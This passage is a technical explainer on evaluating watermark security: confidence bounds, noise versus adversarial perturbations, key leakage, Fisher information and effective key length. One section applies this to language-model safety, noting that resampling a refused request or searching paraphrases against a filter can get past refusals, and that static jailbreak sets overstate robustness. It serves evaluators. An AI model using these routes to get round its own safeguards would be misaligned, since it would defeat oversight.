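The share of correct bits can overstate how much of a message survives, because random guessing would get 50 percent right. Capacity also corrects for this. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, TrustMark-Q kept 59.8 percent of its bits after a crop to 70 percent of each side, which by the formula is worth about 0.03 message bits per embedded bit.

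The model represents damage as noise, which is as likely to strengthen a bit as to weaken it. This limitation matters for security because an adversary who understands the detector can push every number towards the wrong sign at once. A capacity measured under compression doesn't show how small a push would be enough.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Suppose a watermark survives 1,000 independent random trials without a failure. The failure rate $p$ need not be zero. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5 percent when

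$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

At 95 percent confidence, then, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent. (A handy approximation for $n$ clean trials is $3/n$.)

A rate of 0.3 percent sounds small, and for accidental damage it may be. But someone attacking the safeguard can try more than once. The chance that at least one of $m$ independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

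If $p$ is at the upper limit, an attacker has a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95 percent chance in 1,000. The second figure matches the limit's confidence level because the attacker makes as many tries as the evaluator ran trials. An attacker with no skill might therefore get through a safeguard that passed all 1,000 trials. The real rate could be much lower than the limit, but 1,000 trials can't establish that.

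Tighter limits need more trials, and showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kazempourradi and colleagues give 3,688 because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 percent in each tail instead of 5 percent in one. By their convention, the limit after 1,000 trials without a failure is 0.37 percent. Both conventions are common, so evaluators should report which one they use.

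That benchmark tested 85 unmarked photographs in four versions each and found no false matches with the expected message in the 340 tests. If the tests were independent, the upper limit on the false-match rate would be about 1.1 percent. But versions of the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together, so the benchmark treats each photograph as one trial, which raises the limit to 4.2 percent.

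The same caution applies to the attacker's repeated tries, because the 95 percent figure holds only if each try is a fresh draw of both the picture and the damage. If all the failures come from a few unusual pictures, trying a robust picture 1,000 times won't help. *SynthID-Image* mentions black-and-white images, logos, sparse drawings and pixel art as difficult cases that standard image collections rarely include. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, one of PixelSeal's fainter settings kept 96.5 percent of its bits across all images but 93.6 percent on the small photographs of the Kodak collection.

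### Why random noise misses small, harmful changes

A larger sample would narrow the limit on the failure rate, but only for the kind of damage in the sample. A linear watermark detector shows how little such a test may reveal about an adversary. The detector multiplies each of the $d$ pixel values by a weight, adds the results and reports a watermark if the total exceeds a threshold, so its border is flat. Let $\mathbf w$ be the list of weights, scaled to length one, and let $r$ be the distance from a marked image to the border.

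The smallest change that stops the detector from reporting the mark moves the image straight towards the border. An adversary who knows $\mathbf w$ can make this change by adding $-r\mathbf w$, which has length $r$, to the image.

Random noise points in some direction $\mathbf v$, also of length one, and only the part of it that lies along $\mathbf w$ moves the image towards or away from the border. That part is $\mathbf w^{T}\mathbf v$. The squares of the $d$ components of $\mathbf v$ add up to 1, and no direction is special, so on average

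$$\mathbb E\left[(\mathbf w^{T}\mathbf v)^2\right] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The useful part of the noise is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length. To cover the distance $r$, the noise needs a length $s$ of about

$$s \approx \sqrt d\, r$$

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d$ is 3,145,728 and its square root is about 1,770. Random noise has to be roughly 1,770 times as large as the adversary's change to have the same effect.

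Suppose an adversary can defeat such a detector by changing a quarter of the colour values by one grey level, which nobody would notice. The average size of that change (its root mean square) is half a grey level per value, so random noise would need an average size of nearly 900 grey levels to defeat the detector, on a scale that has only 256 levels from black to white.

Running more trials hardly helps. If the noise is 100 times as large as the adversary's change, its random direction must still line up with $\mathbf w$ about 18 times better than usual to defeat the detector, which will not happen even in a billion trials. After a million trials, the evaluator could truthfully report a failure rate below three in a million for that noise, even though a change a hundredth of its size would defeat the detector.

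Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the square-root rule for linear classifiers and extended it to borders that curve only slightly. For the extension to hold, the border must be flatter the farther it is from the image. The rule gives an order of magnitude, since the distance to the border varies widely between random directions. Even if the noise can go either way along its direction, half of all directions need a change of more than about $1.5\sqrt d\, r$ to reach the border.

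They also studied an adversary who can choose the best change, but only within a random set of $m$ directions and their combinations. The ratio then falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 1 percent of the possible directions, the adversary needs a change only about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible. Being able to search a small share of the directions therefore removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against noise.

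They tested this on four image-recognition networks, with 1,000 images for each. As they narrowed the adversary's choice from all directions to 1 percent of them, the average size of the change stayed within about 10 percent of the prediction. In cross-sections, the borders between classes also looked nearly flat, except where the borders between different pairs of classes met. The evidence is good for those classifiers, but none was a watermark detector. The systematic measurements also stopped at 1 percent of the directions, well short of the single random direction of pure noise.

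The rule also does not cover every routine edit. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for linear classifiers under both kinds of noise, provided that the weights point in a random direction. Compression and cropping are far from random in this sense. Compression removes particular kinds of detail, and if the watermark is in that detail, the damage can be much worse than from noise of the same size. TrustMark-Q's perfect score under noise and poor score under spatial changes are consistent with this.

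### What routine tests are good for

Routine tests are still useful. Most people who crop a photograph have no interest in its watermark, and a watermark that they can remove by accident is useless. Results from these tests should be described the way Kazempourradi and colleagues describe theirs, as "survival of ordinary distribution rather than security against a motivated adversary".

Failing a test against random or routine perturbations is much more conclusive than passing one. After JPEG compression at quality 75, only 51.8 percent of the bits in an old watermark called DWT-DCT were still correct, barely better than chance, so there was no need to test it against an attacker.

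Routine tests can also reveal differences between systems that look the same at first. AudioSeal, a watermark for sound, comes in a base version and a streaming version, and both kept more than 99 percent of their bits after MP3 compression. The researchers then lowered the sampling rate to 8 kHz, as in ordinary phone audio, and raised it again. The base version still kept 99.9 percent of its bits, but the streaming version kept only 50.5 percent. The streaming version's signal was mostly between about 4 and 6 kHz, and a recording sampled at 8 kHz can't hold frequencies above 4 kHz. A buyer who wants to mark phone calls needs to know this even if no one attacks the system.

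These tests are easy to repeat, so developers can run them after every change to catch regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. The causes can be mundane. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the same compressed files could give different watermark bits on two types of processor because the machines converted colours differently. No adversary was involved, and a developer who tested on only one machine would have missed the problem.

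These tests take some care to repeat, however. The same benchmark also tested fingerprints, which identify a file by comparing a short description of it with a registry. When the researchers reran the fingerprint tests two days later, the image results agreed to within one part in a million. The audio results did not, partly because the program had taken its background music from whichever spare files were on the machine. The researchers then used a set list of files. A fair comparison between two safeguards likewise needs identical inputs, identical damage and a false-alarm rate set in advance.

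### The same kind of test for language models

Typing errors are the closest equivalent to random noise for a filter or a refusal-trained model. The evaluator takes harmful and harmless requests that the safeguard handles correctly, swaps or drops letters at random, and checks whether the decisions stay the same. The test needs harmless requests because a filter that blocks everything misspelt would otherwise get a perfect score.

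Paraphrases also count as routine perturbations if nobody chooses them by their effect. An evaluator who rewrites each request once and records the result is running a routine test. If the evaluator instead rewrites a request a hundred times and keeps the version that gets through, the procedure is an adversarial search because it uses feedback from the filter to choose the paraphrase. This is true even if a program wrote every version without any information about the filter. The phrase "we tested paraphrases" could describe either procedure if a report gives no further detail.

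The square-root calculation doesn't carry over directly to text, since words don't vary smoothly as pixel values do. The repeated-tries calculation, however, applies more literally to text than to images. Many language models generate text partly at random, so a user whose request is refused can get an answer by sending the same request again.

A static test set of old jailbreaks is also a routine test, even though each prompt began as an attack, because the evaluator sends the same prompts regardless of the new defence, as with a fixed list of crops and compression settings. *SynthID-Image* describes a team that searched for attacks by red-teaming, which means playing the adversary, and then added the relevant ones to its automated benchmarks. Rerunning those stored attacks against a later version is regression testing, even though the original search was adversarial.

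The developer may also have trained the new model on the prompts in the set or on similar ones. A low attack success rate then shows that the training worked on those examples, but adversaries who study the defence and write new prompts often succeed where the old prompts fail.

Evaluators can also easily overstate their sample size. Suppose an evaluator combines 20 jailbreak templates with 50 forbidden requests to make 1,000 prompts, and the model refuses them all. If success depends mainly on the template, the evaluator has closer to 20 independent trials than 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Even that limit applies only to templates like the ones people have already collected.

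A static set of old attack prompts is most informative when the safeguard fails it. An adversary who knows the set and can choose prompts freely could reuse any of them, so their success rate should be at least as high as the rate measured on the set. A high measured rate is therefore reason enough to hold back a release.

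## Calculating how many outputs reveal the key

Testing a watermark against noise, compression and cropping can't show whether its key stays secret. An adversary who wants the key has no reason to damage marked items and only needs to collect and compare them. An evaluator could give such a collection to a skilled attacker, but a failed attack might only mean that the attacker wasn't skilled enough. Cayre and colleagues instead calculate how much information the items contain about the key, which limits what attackers can learn from them, even with methods that nobody has invented yet.

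The idea comes from cryptography, where Claude Shannon worked out how much intercepted messages reveal about a cipher's key in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Cayre and colleagues replace the intercepted messages with marked content. They define the *security level* as the number of observations an adversary needs to find the key, or to estimate it accurately enough. This number has to be calculated separately for marked content alone, marked content with the messages it carries, and marked content with its originals.

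### Entropy, leakage and equivocation

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If the key $K$ has the value $k$ with probability $p(k)$, its entropy is

$$H(K) = -\sum_k p(k)\log_2 p(k)$$

For $n$ equally likely keys, the entropy is $\log_2 n$ bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right key when each answer halves the list. The toy scheme has 1,680 possible keys, so its entropy is about 10.7 bits.

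Now suppose the adversary makes $N$ observations, written $O^N$. Some keys become less likely and others impossible. The entropy that remains, averaged over everything the adversary might have seen, is the *equivocation* $H(K \mid O^N)$. The amount by which the entropy has fallen is the *mutual information* between the key and the observations:

$$I(K;O^N) = H(K) - H(K \mid O^N)$$

This is the leakage. An observation that rules out half of the keys, and leaves the rest equally likely, leaks one bit.

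The equivocation never increases as the adversary makes more observations. If it stays at $H(K)$ however many they make, the scheme has *perfect secrecy*. If it falls to zero, only one key fits the observations. Shannon called the number of observations at which this first happens the *unicity distance*, which can serve as the security level for a key of this kind.

### A key made of positions

Cayre and colleagues work through a larger version of the toy scheme, with 512 bits in each string and 64 in the hidden message. The key is again an ordered list of positions, and its entropy is

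$$H(K) = \log_2\frac{512!}{448!} \approx 570 \text{ bits}$$

That is more than twice the length of the longest key in the AES encryption standard, which has 256 bits. Guessing it is hopeless.

If the messages are random and the picture's own bits behave like fair coin tosses, an adversary who has only marked strings can do no better than guess the key. Whatever the key, the 64 chosen positions hold random message bits and the other 448 hold random picture bits, so every possible string is equally likely. Seeing any number of marked strings therefore reveals nothing about the key, which means the leakage is zero and the security level is infinite.

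The marked strings don't even reveal which bits the embedder flipped. Cayre and colleagues call this stronger property *perfect covering*. In watermarking, the content hides the signal, whereas in encryption the key hides the message. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires the key to have at least as much entropy as the message. Perfect covering similarly requires the content to have at least as much entropy as the watermark signal. A blank page has almost no entropy, so a watermark in it can't be perfectly covered, however long the key.

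The "nothing leaks" result depends on both of its conditions. If the message never varies, the 64 key positions never change, while any other position has only a $2/2^N$ chance of staying constant through $N$ strings. The adversary should expect fewer than one of the other 448 positions to have stayed constant after ten strings, and fewer than 0.03 after 15. Reusing the message therefore lets the adversary find the key positions from about a dozen strings, when otherwise no number would be enough.

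The key is just as easy to find if the coin-toss condition fails. Suppose the picture's bits were 1 80 percent of the time and the message bits only 50 percent of the time. Over 100 strings, an ordinary position would be 1 about 80 times and a key position about 50 times. That difference is far larger than chance would produce, so the adversary could identify nearly all the key positions without knowing any of the messages.

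### When the adversary knows the messages

As in the toy scheme, the adversary keeps a list of possible positions for each message bit and crosses off any that disagree with it. A wrong position agrees half the time by chance, so after $N$ known messages each list has an average length of $1 + 511/2^N$. Adding up the uncertainty for all 64 bits gives a limit on the equivocation:

$$H\big(K \mid (Y,M)^N\big) \lesssim 64\,\log_2\left(1 + \frac{511}{2^N}\right)$$

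$Y$ is a marked string and $M$ is its message. When $N$ is 0, the limit is 576 bits. This is slightly above the true entropy of 570 bits because the limit doesn't account for the constraint that two message bits can't share a position.

At first each new pair halves all 64 lists and so leaks about 64 bits. At that rate the equivocation would reach zero after about $\log_2 512 = 9$ pairs, which is Shannon's approximation to the unicity distance, but the fall slows towards the end. After nine pairs the limit is still 64 bits, since each list contains on average one wrong candidate and the right one. An adversary picking at random from each list would get about 63 percent of the positions right. After 15 pairs the limit is 1.4 bits, and the 64 lists together contain about one wrong candidate. The average never reaches exactly zero, because a wrong position can always keep agreeing by chance.

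A bigger key would hardly delay the adversary. Increasing the number of positions from 512 to a million would more than double the key's entropy, to nearly 1,280 bits, but would raise the approximate unicity distance only from 9 pairs to 20.

### When the adversary has the originals

An adversary who compares originals with marked strings spots a key position only when its bit has changed. That happens half the time, because the message bit often matches the bit already there. After $N$ pairs, the expected number of key positions that have shown themselves is

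$$64\left(1 - 2^{-N}\right)$$

The first pair reveals 32 of the 64 on average, and six pairs reveal 63. Cayre and colleagues therefore put the level at about $\log_2 64 = 6$ pairs. The chance that six pairs reveal all 64 is only about 37 percent, but it rises to 94 percent with ten pairs.

The order of the 64 positions remains unknown. They can be arranged in $64!$ ways, so the equivocation never falls below $\log_2(64!)$, or about 296 bits, and the unicity distance doesn't exist. The table compares the three settings. The figures for known messages are upper limits. Those for known originals reach the minimum slightly early because their formula rounds up the number of revealed positions.

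| Items seen | Marked content only, random messages | With messages | With originals | Key positions revealed by the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 570 bits | 576 bits | 570 bits | 0 |
| 1 | 570 | 512 | 462 | 32 |
| 3 | 570 | 385 | 351 | 56 |
| 6 | 570 | 203 | 305 | 63 |
| 9 | 570 | 64 | 296 | nearly 64 |
| 15 | 570 | 1.4 | 296 | nearly 64 |

Remaining key uncertainty, measured in bits, is a poor measure of the damage an adversary can do. After six items, an adversary with originals has 305 bits of uncertainty left, compared with 203 for an adversary with messages. Yet the adversary with originals knows almost exactly where the mark is and can erase it by scrambling 63 positions, while the one with messages still has about nine candidates for every message bit. A report that gave only "296 bits of remaining key uncertainty" would make the scheme look very safe, even though anyone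 with a dozen originals could erase every mark.

Cayre and colleagues add that this adversary can notice when two hidden messages are the same. The adversary can't write a message of their own choosing without the order, but copying one doesn't require it. Someone who knows all 64 positions can copy the bits at those positions from one marked string to another, and the decoder will read the same message in both. In a system that hides customer numbers, this is enough to frame a customer whose picture the adversary already has. (Cayre and colleagues exclude copying attacks from their theory because they see them as a fault in how an application uses its watermark.)

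### When the key is continuous

A key that is a list of positions is discrete, so one could in principle write out every possible key and rule out the wrong ones. In spread-spectrum watermarking, the key is a set of secret patterns whose values can be any real numbers, so an adversary never finds it exactly but can estimate it more and more closely.

Equivocation is then hard to interpret. The usual formula for the entropy of a continuous quantity gives $\log_2 L$ bits for a number that is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length $L$. If $L$ is 1, the entropy is zero, although the number is still unknown, and if $L$ is one half, the entropy is negative. Switching from metres to centimetres also changes the entropy. Because zero entropy no longer means certainty, there is no unicity distance to calculate. Mutual information still measures leakage, and some later researchers kept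 to Shannon's approach. *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking Security* (Pérez-Freire and Perez-González, 2009) measured security by equivocation and found that the security of many schemes in practical use "can be fairly low".

Cayre and colleagues turned to a tool from statistics, *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the data distinguish one value of an unknown number from its close neighbours. Let $p(o;\theta)$ be the probability density of an observation $o$ when the unknown number is $\theta$. Then

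$$J(\theta) = \mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(o;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

If a small change in $\theta$ would make the observed data much more or less likely, $J$ is large and the data pin $\theta$ down well. The *Cramér-Rao bound* turns this into a limit on accuracy. For any estimator $\hat\theta$ that is unbiased, meaning right on average,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \ge \frac{1}{J(\theta)}$$

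Information from independent observations adds up, so with $N$ of them the limit becomes $1/(N J)$, where $J$ is the information in one.

As an example, suppose that the embedder adds the same secret value $w$ to one number in every picture. The picture's own number varies around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal distribution, and the adversary sees only the sum $y = x + w$. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density is $-(y-w)^2/2\sigma^2$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $(y-w)/\sigma^2$, which equals $x/\sigma^2$, and the average square of that is $1/\sigma^2$. With $N$ pictures, the standard error of an unbiased estimate is therefore at least

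$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

If $\sigma$ is 10 and $w$ is 1, the watermark has a hundredth of the content's power, since power scales with the square of amplitude. After 100 pictures, the typical error is at least 1, as large as the secret value. After 10,000, it could fall to 0.1.

A watermark has many such values, which may vary together, so the Fisher information is a matrix. In this example it equals $N\mathcal R_X^{-1}$, where $\mathcal R_X$ is the covariance matrix of the content. The open-archive version of the paper by Cayre and colleagues gives a quarter of this, because it keeps a factor of one half that should cancel in the derivative. An evaluator who used the printed formula would overestimate by a factor of four how many observations the watermark can withstand. The error doesn't affect the paper's results for spread spectrum, which are derived separately.

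### The spread-spectrum result

The spread-spectrum embedder has one secret pattern, or *carrier*, for each message bit. It adds the carrier to the content for a 0 and subtracts it for a 1. With $N_c$ carriers $\mathbf u_1, \dots, \mathbf u_{N_c}$, the marked content is

$$\mathbf y = \mathbf x + \gamma\,\frac{a_1\mathbf u_1 + \dots + a_{N_c}\mathbf u_{N_c}}{\sqrt{N_c}}$$

where $\mathbf x$ is the original, $\gamma$ sets the strength, and each $a$ is $+1$ for a 0 and $-1$ for a 1. The carriers are at right angles to each other so that the bits don't interfere. If the squared values of each carrier average one, the watermark's power per value is $\gamma^2$ and the content's is $\sigma_x^2$. (Cayre and colleagues say that each carrier has a total length of one, but that doesn't fit their own formula for the power ratio, and this scaling does.)

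For an adversary who knows the messages, the calculation is much the same as for a single secret value, except that the carriers share the watermark's power. The squared error in each value of a carrier is at least

$$\frac{N_c\,\sigma_x^2}{N\gamma^2}$$

and the security level is the part of this that doesn't depend on $N$:

$$N^\star = N_c\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\gamma^2}$$

The security level is the number of carriers times the content's power divided by the watermark's power. A watermark with 64 carriers and a hundredth of the content's power has a security level of 6,400 pairs of marked items and messages. A watermark with the same power but only one carrier would have a level of 100, as in the example with a single value.

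With 6,400 pairs, the error in the best unbiased estimate of a carrier is about as large as the carrier. The error shrinks gradually as pairs are added, from about three times the size of the carrier with 640 pairs to half its size with 25,600 and a tenth with 640,000. The security level $N^\star$ is thus a scale for judging accuracy rather than the point at which the key becomes known. Whether an adversary needs more or fewer items than $N^\star$ depends on how accurate an estimate they need. A later measure, the effective key length, starts from that required accuracy.

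Under the formula, doubling a watermark's amplitude quadruples its power and cuts the level from 6,400 to 1,600. A designer who strengthens the mark so that it survives more compression therefore makes its key easier to estimate. Spreading the same power over more carriers raises the level, but each bit then has less power and is easier to lose to noise. The formula doesn't include the number of values in the content, so marking larger pictures at the same relative power doesn't raise the level.

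### Spread spectrum without the messages, or with the originals

Unlike the scheme with secret positions, spread spectrum leaks information about the key even when the adversary has only marked items with random messages. Adding a carrier shifts the content in one direction or its opposite, so marked items vary slightly more along the carriers than unmarked content would. Cayre and colleagues find the same security level as for known messages, 6,400 in the example, and call this "quite surprising".

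The adversary doesn't know the order of the carriers or their signs, so they can't tell which message bit a carrier belongs to, or whether adding it means 0 or 1. For 64 carriers this leaves $64! \times 2^{64}$ possibilities, or 360 bits, but it gives little protection. An adversary who had accurate carriers and then learned roughly 20 of the hidden messages could normally work out both the order and the signs, because two message bits are unlikely to match, or to be exact opposites, in all of those messages.

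The figure for marked items alone is less well supported than the one for known messages. For a single carrier, Cayre and colleagues derive the limit in full, treating the unknown messages as extra quantities to estimate. For several carriers, the ambiguity about order and sign means that the Fisher information matrix has no inverse, which the Cramér-Rao bound requires. They describe a way around this problem but find the calculation too cumbersome, so they use the single-carrier formula with the power divided by $N_c$.

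An adversary who also has the originals can subtract each one from its marked version, which leaves only the watermark, with no content to act as noise. Every watermark made with the key is a combination of the same 64 carriers, so 64 pairs are enough to find the space that contains them all, as long as none of the messages is a linear combination of the others. Finding the individual carriers takes more pairs. Cayre and colleagues cite an algorithm that can recover them, up to order and sign, from more than $N_c^2$ pairs ($N_c^2$ is 4,096 here). The Cramér-Rao bound is not useful in this case, because when messages are made of plus and minus ones, the adversary can recover the carriers without error from a finite number of pairs.

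| What the adversary has | Secret positions (512 positions, 64 bits) | Spread spectrum (64 carriers, a hundredth of the content's power) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked content only, random messages | No number of items is enough | About 6,400 items, with order and signs unknown |
| Marked content and messages | About 9 pairs by Shannon's approximation, 15 for near-certainty | 6,400 pairs |
| Marked content and originals | About 6 pairs for nearly all positions, but never their order | 64 pairs for the space that contains the carriers; over 4,096 for the carriers, with order and signs unknown |

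The columns are not directly comparable, so they don't show that spread spectrum is hundreds of times as secure against an adversary who knows the messages. Nine is roughly the number of outputs at which a discrete key becomes unique, while 6,400 is the number at which the error in a continuous key shrinks to the size of the key. Cayre and colleagues use the symbol $N^\star$ for both but warn that the definitions differ. Comparing rows within one scheme is safer and shows how much security depends on the setting. An evaluator who reported only the marked-content result for secret positions would call the scheme perfectly secure, even though a few leaked messages would break it.

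A security level is most informative when compared with the number of items that one key marks. A generator that marks a million pictures with the same 64 carriers passes a security level of 6,400 before it has made 1 percent of them. One item may also supply more than one observation. If a video system marks each block of a film separately with the same carriers, a single film could supply thousands.

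### What the figures assume

The spread-spectrum levels depend on a simple model of the content, in which every value follows a normal distribution around zero with the same variance and is independent of its neighbours. Photographs don't fit this model, because most pixels are easy to predict from those around them, as in a smooth patch of sky. Cayre and colleagues say that the derivation can be adapted to content whose values are related or whose statistics vary from place to place, but the number 6,400 comes from the simple model.

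The formula uses the content's full power for $\sigma_x^2$ because it assumes that the adversary can't predict any of the content. If they could predict 90 percent of its power without removing any of the watermark, only a tenth would be left to hide the carriers, and the level would fall to 640. If they had the original, nothing would be left to hide the carriers. A level based on the full power of a photograph may therefore be much too high, which would make the watermark look more secure than it is.

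The second assumption is that the observations are independent, since Fisher information adds up only if they are. Real collections often violate this because they contain near-duplicates. Ten copies of the same marked picture reveal no more about the key than one. But ten versions of the same picture with different hidden messages could reveal far more than ten unrelated pictures, because the adversary can subtract one from another and cancel most of the content. The number of files could therefore lead the evaluator to overestimate or underestimate how much the adversary can learn.

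The figure for known messages also covers only plain spread spectrum, in which the message alone determines whether the embedder adds or subtracts each carrier. Some schemes also adjust the strength of each carrier to suit the content. Even an adversary who knows the message then doesn't know exactly what the embedder added, and Cayre and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply.

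The Cramér-Rao bound covers only unbiased estimators, but an adversary can use a biased one. With few observations, an estimate that leans towards zero is wrong on average but can have a smaller squared error than any unbiased one. Prior knowledge also helps the adversary, for example knowing that the carriers come from a particular random-number generator. Under the model's other assumptions, the bound is a good guide when observations are plentiful but a weaker one when they are scarce, which is the case that matters to an evaluator who wants to know how soon an attack might start to work.

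These calculations don't measure how much computing an attack would take. Shannon treated the information needed to determine a key and the work needed to find it as separate questions. So did Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), whose *Watermarking security part two* examines the computing power that practical estimators need and uses simulations to check the levels from the theory. Even when an adversary has enough information to determine the key, finding it can take an enormous amount of computing. In RSA encryption, the public key completely determines the private one, so the equivocation is zero before anyone has sent a message, and security rests entirely on the work of factoring a large number. The scheme with secret positions lacks this protection, because an adversary who has the messages only has to cross positions off 64 lists, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second.

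## Judging when an approximate key is enough

Leakage figures measure how much marked items reveal about a key, but not how much of the key an adversary needs, which depends on the detector. Equivocation is calculated without the detector. Bas and Furon (2012) made this objection in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* and proposed a measure that includes the detector. They returned to it in a 2013 journal article. The objection applies equally to Fisher information.

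A watermark detector has to tolerate damage to the mark, and a detector that does so usually tolerates errors in the key as well. Bas and Furon give the example of quantization index modulation, which hides a bit by moving a number to the nearest point on one of two grids, one for 0 and the other for 1. The points of each grid are a distance $\Delta$ apart, and the points for 1 lie halfway between the points for 0. The key is a secret shift that the embedder applies to both grids. Anyone who guesses this shift to within $\Delta/4$ can read the bits of an undamaged item correctly. A random guess is that close half the time, however many digits the designer used to store the shift.

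A cipher tolerates much less error in the key. If 127 of the 128 bits of an AES key are right, the message still decrypts to gibberish, and only one key in $2^{128}$ works.

### Equivalent keys and the effective key length

Bas and Furon call a key $k'$ *equivalent* to the true key $k$ if it finds the mark often enough in items that the embedder marked with $k$. Let $e(X,k)$ be a random item $X$ marked with $k$, and let $d(y,k')$ be 1 if the detector finds a mark in $y$ using $k'$, and 0 otherwise. The set of equivalent keys is

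$$\mathcal K_{eq}(k,\varepsilon) = \{k' : \mathbb P[d(e(X,k),k')=0] \le \varepsilon\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an equivalent key misses at most 5 percent of the marked items. Now suppose the adversary makes $N$ observations and proposes a candidate key. If $P(\varepsilon,N)$ is the probability that the candidate is equivalent to the true key, averaged over keys and observations, the *effective key length* is

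$$\ell(\varepsilon,N) = -\log_2 P(\varepsilon,N) \text{ bits}$$

Suppose that one random key in 1,024 is close enough to work. The effective key length is then 10 bits, even if the program stores a 128-bit key. An adversary who can check each candidate will need about a thousand guesses. If the adversary studies some marked pictures first and their candidate then works one time in eight, the effective length is 3 bits. The grid example has an effective length of 1 bit before the adversary has seen anything.

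This definition concerns keys that can find a mark. Bas and Furon note that equivalence could also mean that $k'$ can embed a mark that the true key detects. An evaluator worried about forgery needs this second definition, and the two definitions may admit different sets of keys.

For Broken Arrows and similar watermarks, whose detectors accept anything inside a cone around a secret direction in $M$ dimensions, one can calculate the effective length from the geometry. A candidate direction at an angle $\theta$ from the true one has its own cone, which overlaps the true cone. Bas and Furon look for the largest $\theta$ at which the candidate's cone still contains 95 percent of the marked items. The chance that a random direction falls within that angle gives

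$$\ell = -\log_2\left(1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The expression in the outer brackets is the formula for the false-alarm rate of one cone, but with a smaller angle. In 128 dimensions, an effective length of 100 bits corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. A candidate can therefore be off by up to about 36 degrees and still work, but almost no random direction comes that close.

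The same formula shows how a strong mark can weaken the key. If the embedder pushed every item to the centre of the cone, any direction within the cone's half-angle of the true key would be good enough. The effective length would then drop to $-\log_2$ of the false-alarm rate, or about 13 bits for a rate of one in 10,000 and 20 bits for one in a million. With fainter marks, the items lie nearer the edge of the cone, and fewer wrong keys can be used to detect them. In Bas and Furon's simulations, the length could exceed 100 bits once the content had about four times the watermark's power.

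Making a given watermark stronger shortens its effective key, but a better embedder can improve both robustness and key security. Bas and Furon compared the Broken Arrows embedder with another that moves items into the same cone by a different route. For the same amount of change to the content, the other embedder withstood random noise better and had a longer effective key.

### How observations shorten the key

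These lengths apply to an adversary who has seen no marked items. Bas and Furon also simulated an adversary who collects a few marked items and uses the direction in which they vary most as the candidate key. They report a "tremendous reduction" in effective length for both embedders, with no more than about 14 items. The length fell faster for Broken Arrows because its marked items vary less in directions other than the secret one, so the adversary needs fewer of them to find the secret direction.

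When the adversary has observations, the measured effective key length is only an upper limit, because somebody may find a better way to turn the observations into a candidate, which would raise the probability of success and shorten the effective key. Leakage calculations err toward too short a key, because they include information that no known method may be able to extract. Reporting both can show how far the best known attack is from the theoretical limit.

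The number of simulations limits the effective key length that counting successes can establish. Bas and Furon used 100 million simulated collections for each setting. If none had produced a working key, the success probability could still have been as high as three in 100 million, at 95 percent confidence, which corresponds to an effective length of about 25 bits. Establishing a longer length requires geometry or special methods for estimating rare events.

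Bas and Furon used geometry to estimate the effective key length for the BOWS-2 contest, whose version of Broken Arrows used 30 secret cones in a 256-dimensional space. They assumed that the adversary knew the space, and measured the angle on 10,000 marked images. Each cone contributed about 35 bits, so guessing all 30 would take more than 1,050 bits. But the program generated the cones from a 128-bit seed, and an adversary could try seeds instead. Bas and Furon concluded that the effective key length was 128 bits and that no contestant could have found the key by random search.

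That conclusion applies only to adversaries who have no marked pictures, so it doesn't conflict with Bas and Westfeld's methods for estimating the key from many marked pictures. The figure also depends on what counts as success. Each marked picture lies in one of the 30 cones, so an adversary who is content to find the mark in about a thirtieth of the pictures needs to guess only one cone. Under the same assumptions, that would take tens of billions of guesses, which is feasible on a computer. The choice of $\varepsilon$ is therefore part of the threat model, and a report should give it next to the key length.

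### Four classes of security

An effective key length applies only to one adversary with one collection of marked content. *Kerckhoffs-based embedding security classes for WOA data-hiding* (Cayre and Bas, 2008) instead classifies watermarks by what an adversary could learn from an unlimited collection of marked content alone (a watermarked only attack, or "WOA"). The classes apply to spread-spectrum methods, whose secret carriers span a small part, or *subspace*, of the space of all possible content.

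| Class | What marked content can reveal | What the adversary still cannot learn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecurity | The carriers themselves | At most their order and signs | Classical spread spectrum |
| Key-security | The subspace that contains the carriers | Which directions in the subspace are the carriers | Circular watermarking |
| Subspace-security | That the content carries a mark | The carriers and their subspace | One version of natural watermarking |
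| Stego-security | Nothing, because marked and unmarked content have the same statistics | Even whether a mark is present | Another version of natural watermarking |

Let $p(Y \mid K)$ be the probability distribution of marked content under key $K$, and $p(X)$ that of unmarked content. Stego-security means that $p(Y \mid K) = p(X)$ for every key. Subspace-security requires only that $p(Y \mid K)$ be the same for every key, and key-security requires only that it be the same for keys that share a subspace.

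Under key-security, an adversary who knows the subspace can't read or write a message, but can still erase the mark with much less damage by concentrating it there. Key-security need not reduce robustness much. Cayre and Bas found that circular watermarking, which is key-secure, was about as robust as insecure classical spread spectrum.

The upper two classes have been hard to reach in photographs. Mathon, Cayre and Bas compared natural and circular watermarking with two classical schemes on 2,000 holiday pictures and concluded that key-security was the highest class attainable in practice. *A study on the security levels of spread-spectrum embedding schemes* (2018) reports that researchers had rarely used the classes in theoretical analysis in the ten years since they were published, because the analysis is difficult.

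Even the highest class, stego-security, guarantees nothing once the adversary has more than marked content. The scheme with secret positions would be stego-secure when its messages and content are random, but an adversary who knows the messages in about 15 strings can recover nearly the whole key.

### The security ratio

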